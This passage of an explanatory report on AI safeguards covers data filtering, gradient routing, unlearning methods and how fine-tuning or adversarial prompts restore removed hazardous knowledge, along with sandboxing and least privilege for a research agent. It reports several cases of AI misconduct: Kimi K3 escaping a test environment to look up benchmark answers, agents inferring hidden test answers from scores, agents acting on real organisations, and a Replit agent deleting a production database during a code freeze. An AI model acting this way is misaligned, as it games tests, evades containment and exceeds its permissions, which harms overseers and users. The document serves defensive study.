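The effect was hard to measure with WMDP-Bio, because a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped developing their unfiltered model once it scored 50%, so the full test could hardly distinguish a model that knew the answers from one that used this trick. They therefore used two stricter versions. One removed the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the answers alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions and made the model rate each answer separately.

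The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the otherwise identical unfiltered model but better than models given circuit breaking, a treatment applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models showed no overall loss on 53 exam subjects outside biology and medical genomics, or on tests of common sense and reading.

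The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the collection of hazardous documents for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas developers had usually been able to undo earlier safeguards, added after training, within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. This resistance is an advantage for a research assistant that will need further training. With Exclusive Unlearning, by contrast, 400 ordinary examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour.

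The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, calls data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after release. But its protection may not be permanent. Each attack by O'Brien and colleagues took only about 17 hours on two GPUs and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and a well-funded attacker could use far more computing power and text.

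The results are also limited evidence about the risk of real weapons. The models were not trained as chatbots or agents, and WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, whereas making a weapon also requires planning, laboratory work and troubleshooting. The study shows that developers can keep a body of facts out of a small model, but it does not show that a filtered research agent would be unable to help someone make a pathogen.

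O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the hazardous documents with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the collection twice, once with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and once with drastic changes. Training on the false documents had no convincing advantage over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

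### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it addresses a weakness that filtering does not. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

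This risk is smaller when the missing facts are easy to find, since someone who can search for the right paper could read it themselves. It is greater when a model can find and combine many papers that its user would not understand. An agent with internet access could do this by itself, so filtering works best if the group also controls what the assistant reads.

The same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let its model consult it only when working for trusted users. The sycophancy group's answer key works similarly, supplying medical facts only for the questions that need them.

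### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering is sensitive to missed documents, because each one can change any weight in the network. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), leaves the hazardous documents in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns from them.

In ordinary training, each document produces a gradient, a set of numbers that indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In a simple version, developers divide the weights into a shared part, $\theta_s$, and a smaller part reserved for the hazardous subject, $\theta_h$. For each document $x$, the updates are

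$$\theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - \eta\,(1 - z(x))\,\nabla_{\theta_s} L(x), \qquad \theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the error, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, and $z(x)$ is 1 if the classifier has labelled the document hazardous and 0 otherwise. A document labelled hazardous therefore changes only the reserved weights. When training is finished, the developers set those weights to zero.

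The method can tolerate some missed documents because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something about virology, they help predict any virology text, including text without a label. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so the shared weights learn less from it. Cloud and colleagues found that the method localised capabilities even when they labelled only part of the relevant data.

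Selective gradient masking refines this method. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beyond Data Filtering* on two small problems: removing one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it balanced removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest better than filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

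Another advantage is that one training run produces two models. The developers can keep the complete version for trusted users and release the version without the reserved weights. They can compare the two to measure how removing the weights affects performance, without training a separate model. An ordinary model would still be useful for checking whether the routing itself did any harm.

The experiments used models far smaller than a modern research assistant. The method also still needs a classifier to recognise the subject, and it presumably can't remove an ability that the shared weights can rebuild from other material. That is a serious limitation for hacking, which draws on much of what a good programmer knows.

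### A hacking skill that nobody trained

Anthropic has tried to reduce hacking skill while training a leading model, Claude Opus 4.7. It is hard to tell whether such an attempt worked without comparing the model to an otherwise identical one trained with no such attempt, since a low score on hacking tests could reflect either the attempt or the model's general ability.

Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's deliberate training. This is a weaker measure than filtering, because the model presumably still read a great deal about software security on the web. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5 on tests that Anthropic ran with its safeguards switched off.

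| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model at least triggered a memory flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average number of 16 steps towards an exploit completed | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
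| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find flaws in open-source programs without hints and then exploit them. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes and has to choose one it can turn into an exploit. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack and recover when a step goes wrong. The ExploitBench averages come from runs in which the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

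Opus 5 produced almost six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, even though nobody deliberately trained it to write them. Ordinary programming involves tracing crashes, working out how programs use memory and trying again after failed attempts, and improving these skills also makes a model better at hacking.

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Finding flaws may come almost automatically with programming skill, while writing reliable exploits may take more specialised practice. If so, a developer could limit a model's skill at writing exploits to some extent. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from these scores which difference explains the gap.

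The gap was also smaller in a broader test. The AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated computer networks to attack. The model took over one, a company network called The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. The simulations had no active defenders, but the institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack a small, poorly secured company network once it had gained access. So even without deliberate training in hacking, this general model reached a level that many groups would consider dangerous.

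### What filtering took back from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company said it wanted to publish the weights but did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). During development, it had noticed that the model's hacking skill rose steadily with further training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the text used late in training and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

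Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, which somebody must have added. Opus 5 is therefore the better example of a skill that arose without deliberate training. Kimi is the better test of filtering because Moonshot also measured a version without it.

The test was to write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. According to Constantin, the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The share of the rise that filtering took back was therefore

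$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

or about a sixth.

This understates the effect somewhat, because scores get squeezed together near 100%. The filtered model failed on 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. In log-odds, which allow for this squeezing, filtering reversed about 27% of the rise, so most of the new skill remained by either measure.

There are at least three possible reasons:

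- The filter may have missed relevant documents and tasks.
- The filtering may have come too late. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as K3, which had presumably already read about hacking during its earlier training.
- The skill may come mostly from general coding and reasoning, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

A single comparison with one twin can't distinguish between these explanations. Moonshot could learn more by training several versions with increasingly strict filters. If the exploit score kept falling while the coding score held steady, missed material would be the likely cause. If both scores fell together, the skills would be hard to separate. Testing the late-filtering explanation would require training a new model on filtered data from the beginning, which is much more expensive.

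Filtering did achieve Moonshot's narrower aim. The company's tests put a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, so Kimi would have been better at hacking than its rival without filtering, but the released version was not. This standard depends on what other models can do, though. If every developer may release a model slightly less dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the standard loosens each time somebody releases a stronger model. The sycophancy group's danger threshold stays fixed when other models improve.

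Anyone can now download the model's 2.8 trillion parameters from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The closest outside evidence of its hacking skill comes from the older K3. NIST, the American government's standards institute, reports that in a joint evaluation K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. The filtered K3.1 Pro would probably get further in The Last Ones than K3 did, because it did much better on Moonshot's own test.

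### Facts and skills

The biology and hacking results differ partly because the tests measure different things. WMDP-Bio tests what a model knows, while Moonshot's test gives the model the source code and a hint, then measures what it can do with them. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they asked questions with the abstract in the prompt, and filtering failed on those questions too. An attacker often has a copy of the target software, so a model used for hacking can work from the code instead of relying on what it learned in training.

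Developers can keep a fact out of a model by filtering its training data if the fact appears in a limited number of recognisable documents and is hard to infer from others. The mutations that let a virus spread between mammals are an example. Skill at exploiting software is harder to filter out because it comes from thousands of examples of debugging, most of which don't mention security. A filter strict enough to remove those examples would also remove what the model needs to learn programming.

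Most hazards involve both knowledge and skill. A hacker benefits from knowing particular techniques for getting around a program's defences, and filtering those out may account for the drop in Kimi's score. Making a pathogen also requires skill at planning and solving problems, which a filtered research assistant would still have. Filtering should therefore help most where a missing fact would stop the work, and least where a capable model could discover what it needs by trial and error. A program that crashes gives immediate feedback, whereas a biology experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks. Filtering therefore has an advantage in biology, which may last even as models get better at reasoning.

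### What the sycophancy group can filter

The group can't afford to pre-train a capable model, but it could choose an open-weight model whose developer has already filtered the data. Kimi K3.1 Pro looks good enough at the programming, since it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But the group's invented danger threshold for intrusion is 40% of test tasks, and if the group applied it to Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro would be far above it. The older K3 would be below it at 33.3%, though a serious attempt to elicit the skill could well push K3 over.

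For biology, the group would have trouble telling which models had the right material removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. The group would have to run its own tests on the model it downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues released well-documented models, but these are much too weak to run the experiments.

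The group does control any training it adds. If it fine-tunes the assistant on records of past research projects, it can leave out security work and biology, and it can check that none of its practice tasks rewards tampering with the scoring program. It should not filter out material on manipulation in the same way, because that would remove much of what the project is about.

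## Unlearning dangerous capabilities after training

The sycophancy group can't filter the data a downloaded model was trained on, but it can train the model further to unlearn the dangerous parts. This takes very little computing power. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve unlearning methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which first came out in October 2025, and ran each method for only 125 training steps of four examples.

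### The forget loss and the retain loss

Unlike Exclusive Unlearning, most methods use a forget set, $D_f$, as well as a retain set, $D_r$. The forget set might contain papers on making viruses more transmissible. Training then minimises

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss, $\ell_f$, is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss, $\ell_r$, rises when the model gets worse on the retain set. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second matters compared with the first. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing stops the training from ruining the whole model, and if it is very large, the model hardly forgets anything. Fan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5.

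The retain loss directly protects only what is in the retain set. Researchers often use Wikipedia articles for this set, which contain very little code and no records of experiments.

### Three families of methods

**Lowering the probability of unwanted answers.** The obvious way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the text becomes less probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that this soon makes the model produce gibberish, because gradient ascent keeps pushing a text's probability down about as hard after the model has unlearned it as before.

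Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as the forgetting proceeds. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the changed model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability. Each example's gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.12 once an answer has become a trillion times less probable. A 100-token answer reaches that point when each token becomes about a quarter less probable.

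Zhang and colleagues tested negative preference optimization (NPO) on a model that had learned biographies of 200 invented authors. NPO achieved reasonable results when making the model forget half or more of the biographies, while earlier methods struggled to make it forget a tenth.

**Scrambling internal representations.** NPO's loss depends only on what comes out of the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the middle of the network instead. Each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a random vector, which is of little use to the later layers, while harmless text produces the same activations as before:

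$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the changed model's activations at one chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ sets its size. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They changed only the chosen layer and the two before it. Their first version, called CUT, used a vector computed from prompts about novices and experts.

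**Training targeted refusal.** The simplest version fine-tunes the model on hazardous questions paired with replies such as "I don't know". Another uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on both the refusal and the real answer to make the refusal more probable relative to the answer. Both methods change how the model replies to a question, but neither loss requires removing the knowledge behind the real answer.

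### The WMDP questions

Researchers usually measure the result of unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of this test on their filtered models. The version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

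The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. To check whether they were a good proxy for it, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive. Each model's scores on the two sets were similar, both before unlearning and after it.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, Li and colleagues' method lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Most of the unintended loss was in subjects close to the targeted ones. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh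 the damage.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how such damage spreads. They made 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and unlearned each one separately. With gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. NPO did much less damage, but that damage was also greatest near the forget set and extended to other topics.

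### Twelve methods compared

Fan and colleagues used each of the twelve methods to make an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn biology. Besides giving the usual multiple-choice test, they asked the WMDP questions without requiring a choice of letter, and used another model to judge whether each free-form answer contained the correct fact.

NPO and RMU scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%, but the share of free answers containing the correct fact was 2% for NPO and 16% for RMU, against 70% for the original model. NPO's low figure is less impressive than it looks. When asked to write an answer to one question about virus synthesis, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote a vague, ungrammatical sentence. On the multiple-choice version, both models switched from the right letter to the same wrong one, but NPO had lowered the probability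 of all four letters, whereas RMU had mostly changed their order.

Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO gives more sensible output than gradient ascent. That may well be true for invented biographies, but NPO did not keep the models usable here. The same comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows that a multiple-choice test can miss a lot.

| Test on Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
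| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, free answers containing the correct fact | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| School mathematics, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on school mathematics | 60% | 32% |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on judging sentiment | 53% | 36% |
| WMDP after fine-tuning on the forget set | 69% | 79% |

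The NPO model could no longer solve a single school mathematics problem, so it would be useless as a research assistant. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would miss this, because the two models scored about the same.

The refusal methods had the opposite problem. They looked weak on multiple choice, probably because the scoring only compares the probabilities of the four letters and leaves a model no way to decline. When the models answered freely, the share of answers containing the correct fact ranged from 7% to 38%. The share for the DPO version was 24%, and its mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to the original model's. Overall, Fan and colleagues judged that RMU best balanced forgetting and usefulness.

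They then tried to bring the knowledge back in three ways. The first, in-domain relearning, was to fine-tune on the forget set itself for 100 steps, and it restored the most knowledge. Among the methods with no special protection, NPO and related methods resisted this relearning better than RMU or the refusal methods.

The second was fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics. RMU did better than NPO here, and by a wide margin on Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning the model unlearned with NPO on mathematics brought back much of its hazardous knowledge, which matters for anyone who wants to adapt an assistant after unlearning.

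The third attack was adversarial prompting, in which a program searches for a string of text that gets the model to answer. NPO again did better than RMU, but perhaps only because it is hard to get a useful answer out of a model that writes gibberish. The refusal methods varied most. One offered almost no protection, while another was barely affected by the attack but had the worst balance of forgetting and usefulness of all twelve methods. Resistance to these prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to in-domain relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Most versions built to resist later training did better against all three attacks.

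### Why a score near chance is weak evidence

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows why a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Its method redirects a model's activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP computer security score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU score by less than a point. The knowledge was still in the weights, and anyone who had them could run the model without the redirection.

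RMU does change the weights, so it might remove knowledge from the model, and Li and colleagues found some evidence that it did. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak on one biology question and one computer security question. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but had not succeeded against the unlearned one after more than seven hours.

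Later attacks were much more successful. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites one against a model whose biology score RMU had lowered from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples raised the score back to 62.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived RMU.

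Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether an attacker who has some of the facts a model was supposed to have lost could fine-tune on them to restore other facts that nobody could guess from them. For knowledge from pre-training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the original accuracy. These unlearning methods therefore mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it, even when the model scores close to chance after unlearning.

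Attacks can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng and colleagues showed that a string of text raised an ordinary small model's biology score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They had found the string using a copy of the model trained on the test's questions, so the string presumably contained hints about the answers. An unlearned model given such a string might seem to have retained information that the string supplied. In another test, an unlearned model given an adversarial prompt scored 53.9% on multiple choice but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Deeb and Roger's result is more convincing because they chose facts that the attacker's material could not reveal.

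### Unlearning and untraining

A deeper problem is defining complete removal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning. A company needs untraining when it has trained a model on a data set $D$ and must delete one customer's records, the forget set $S$. It wants the model it would have had without those records, $A(D \setminus S)$, where $A$ is the training procedure. They reserve the word unlearning for cases where the model should lose a whole subject and the forget set is only a sample of the relevant material, as when a safety team wants to remove dangerous knowledge. The reference model is then $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every document in $D$ that represents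 the subject.

Untraining and unlearning can give very different results. Suppose a model has read 5,000 papers on virology and the forget set contains 200 of them. A model retrained without those 200 would learn nearly the same virology from the other 4,800, so perfect untraining would change almost nothing, whereas perfect unlearning would remove what the model learned from all 5,000.

A method designed for the first goal may therefore fail at the second. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target sentence but still produced paraphrases of it. The usual tests can also mislead. A membership inference attack, for example, is an attempt to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. It is a sensible way to check that a customer's records were deleted, but a model could pass it for all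 200 papers and still retain the virology knowledge.

Developers can rarely build either reference for a large language model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining is generally infeasible and that outsiders can't get the training data. The reference still makes sense for a subject such as virology, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to it on a small scale.

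There may be no reference model for a general ability. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such abilities from their definition of unlearning and give edge detection, an early step in recognising images, as an example. Many different training examples may contribute to edge detection, with no natural subset to remove.

Planning looks similar. Recipes, travel guides, chess commentaries and software manuals can all teach a model to order steps and prepare for problems. A model would still learn to plan from these if developers deleted only the documents labelled as plans, and deleting everything that helped might leave too little text to learn a language from. Nobody can say what the same model would have been like had it never learned to plan. Experiment design is no easier to isolate, since a model can learn to change one thing at a time from a bug report as well as a scientific paper.

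Developers could train a model to fail tests of planning, but they would have no standard for judging whether the ability had been completely removed. They could only report that stated methods, within a stated budget, did not elicit it. If the worry is that the model could plan how to make a pathogen, it makes more sense to have it unlearn the specialist facts the plan would need.

### What the sycophancy assistant could unlearn

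Biology is the best candidate for unlearning because a paper on reconstructing viruses has little in common with a training script. Su and colleagues found that such differences help predict the damage from unlearning. Their best predictor used only the texts and how they related to each other. For gradient ascent on Llama, it explained about 71% of the variation in damage on a new topic. The group could similarly compare possible forget sets with its own code and notes before changing any weights.

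Computer security is much riskier. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 of the WMDP computer security questions, of which 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as how to change a file's permissions, run a job in the background or compress a file. An assistant does these things all day. If a model that began at 58% kept its usual accuracy on those 20 and guessed the rest, it would score

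$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

so a score of 25% would suggest that it had lost harmless skills too. The forget set is also a poor match for the questions. *SHRED* (2026) looked for any long keyword from each correct answer in the matching forget set, and found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of those on computer security. To push that score down to chance, a method probably has to damage knowledge that the forget set never mentions.

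Similarly, *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) found that unlearning knowledge of cyberattacks also harmed knowledge of data structures and computer organisation, while a lower average score hid the fact that some attack skills survived. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that applying existing unlearning methods to code left models practically unusable for writing it. The paper proposes a gentler method, but it aims to remove particular problematic code, not hacking skill in general.

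| Subject | Likely harm to the experiment code | The group's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing or enhancing viruses | Little | Unlearn |
| Everyday medicine | Little | Keep if possible, with the answer key as a backup |
| Using ready-made attack tools | Some, through neighbouring computing knowledge | Try on a copy of the model |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Severe, because it overlaps with debugging | Leave in place and restrict access |
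| Files, permissions and background jobs | Severe | Keep |
| Planning and experiment design | Severe | Keep |

For the biology, RMU is the better starting point, since NPO damaged written work too much. The group should add its own code, experiment logs and sample conversations to the retain set. This is safer when removing biology than when removing hacking, because the group's material has less in common with biology. Li and colleagues found that their method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since similar text could teach the unwanted knowledge again. Everyday medicine is also a problem, because it resembles the biology being removed.

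Any fine-tuning on past projects should come before the unlearning. The group should then run the same tests on the model just before and just after it:

- WMDP biology questions, with both multiple-choice and free answers.
- Everyday medicine and general biology, where damage is most likely.
- Written mathematics and instruction-following, which would have exposed the broken NPO model.
- The coding, experiment-design and interpretation tasks from the task floor, followed by complete sycophancy runs.

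Twenty complete runs would miss all but a large loss, so the group also needs many short coding tasks. Because it gives both versions the same tasks, it can count only the ones where the result changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model solves 340 of 400 tasks and the unlearned one solves 320. The unlearned model fails 30 that the original solved and solves 10 that the original failed. A standard test for paired results gives

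$$z = \frac{30-10}{\sqrt{30+10}} \approx 3.2$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 500 times, so the loss is real, even though it is only five percentage points. The group could then raise $\lambda$, add more code to the retain set, or accept the loss if the complete runs still meet the task floor. It should not assume that unlearning will work smoothly on a model capable enough for the task. RMU's main results come from models with at most 34 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size, and none of these studies had an unlearned model carry out a research project.

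## Restricting tools, information, memory and budget

Even after unlearning, the sycophancy assistant can find and exploit software flaws, because removing that skill would ruin its ability to program. But the group can limit what the assistant can reach by running it on machines that hold nothing valuable and have no internet connection. The group can also limit what the assistant remembers and how long it runs.

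These limits are in the software and hardware around the model, so they no longer apply if someone runs the model elsewhere. For example, TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets other organisations run the model on their own infrastructure, which would not have the group's restrictions. If the group builds its assistant on a public model, outside limits can only prevent harm done through the group's own deployment. They are still useful because that deployment is where the assistant gets access to the group's data, passwords and computers.

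### Least privilege for an agent

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. AI agents often have much more. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call all of its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains the temptation: agents are valuable because they are flexible, so developers give them many tools and credentials at the start. The paper lists five levels at which developers can narrow this access:

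- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- what the tool may act on, such as one folder or one recipient
- how much data the tool returns
- how much authority a helper agent receives

A research assistant can write and run code, so giving it a short list of tools isn't enough to limit what it can do. If the group removes a tool for deleting files but leaves a Python interpreter, the assistant can still delete a file with one line of Python. The operating system therefore has to restrict which files and network addresses the assistant's programs, and any programs they start, can access.

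The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. In May 2026, it and agencies from four other countries co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, restrict them to an approved list of tools, and stop them from changing their own permissions. In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC adds that access should last only as long as the agent needs it.

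According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published more specific interim advice on 20 August, while formal guidance was still in preparation. Several incidents had prompted the advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to attack an open-source software project, which it could not have reached without an outside connection.

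The NCSC's interim advice is to always run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls which files, machines and networks they can reach. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. The lowest gives the agent unrestricted access, while the highest allows no outside connection and requires the model itself to run on local hardware. A group with an open-weight model can reach the highest level if it has enough hardware to run it.

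The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit a weakness in its sandbox. Kimi K3 had already escaped a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. This is a problem for the sycophancy group, because the hacking skill it had to leave in the model is the one most likely to help the model escape the sandbox. The group should therefore use several layers of isolation and run the assistant on separate machines, so that one configuration mistake doesn't expose everything else.

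### Permissions for the sycophancy assistant

The table sets out what least privilege might mean for the sycophancy project. The numbers are invented.

| Resource | What the assistant may do | What the group withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Read the original weights and save retrained copies in a project folder | Changing the original or releasing a copy |
| Training data | Read, write and edit practice conversations | Real users' conversations |
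| Development test | Read the questions and answer key, and run the scoring program | Changing any of them |
| Hidden test | Submit a retrained model three times a day and receive one rounded score | The questions, the key and the results for single answers |
| Literature | Search papers that people have downloaded | The open web, and papers on biology or computer attacks |
| Programs | Run Python and the installed training software | Administrator rights |
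| Network | Contact the group's job server | Every other address |
| Credentials | Use one key that expires at the end of the run | Researchers' own accounts |
| Logs | Add entries | Editing or deleting entries |
| Memory | Keep notes on this project's experiments | Notes from other projects |
| Helper agents | Start two, with the same permissions or fewer | Any budget beyond the project's own |
| Computing | Use one GPU for ten hours per run, and 400 GPU-hours in all | More hardware without a person's approval |

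The hidden test needs the tightest limits because Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Giving an agent only three rounded scores a day would make this too slow to be worthwhile.

Restricting the literature limits what the assistant can learn as well as what it can access. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use hazardous biology when it was in the prompt, so an assistant that has unlearned virology could still learn some of it from a paper. A closed collection also reduces the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them. The restriction probably won't hurt the assistant's work much, since Chen and colleagues' agents did no detectably worse on sycophancy without internet access.

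### The deleted database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The agent had been building an application for Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr.AI. Some accounts say that it deleted the company's codebase, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". The database contained executives' contact details, and Replit recovered it, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

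A production database is the one the working application uses. An agent developing the application can normally work on a copy, so it doesn't need permission to write to the original. If the agent had only had access to a copy, Lemkin would have lost just some test data in the same deletion. Replit drew the same conclusion and began separating development databases from production ones automatically.

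The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The agent still had write access to the database, so nothing stopped it when it ignored or misunderstood the instruction. A more reliable freeze would have removed that access until a person restored it. In its interim advice, the NCSC likewise says "do not rely on prompting alone."

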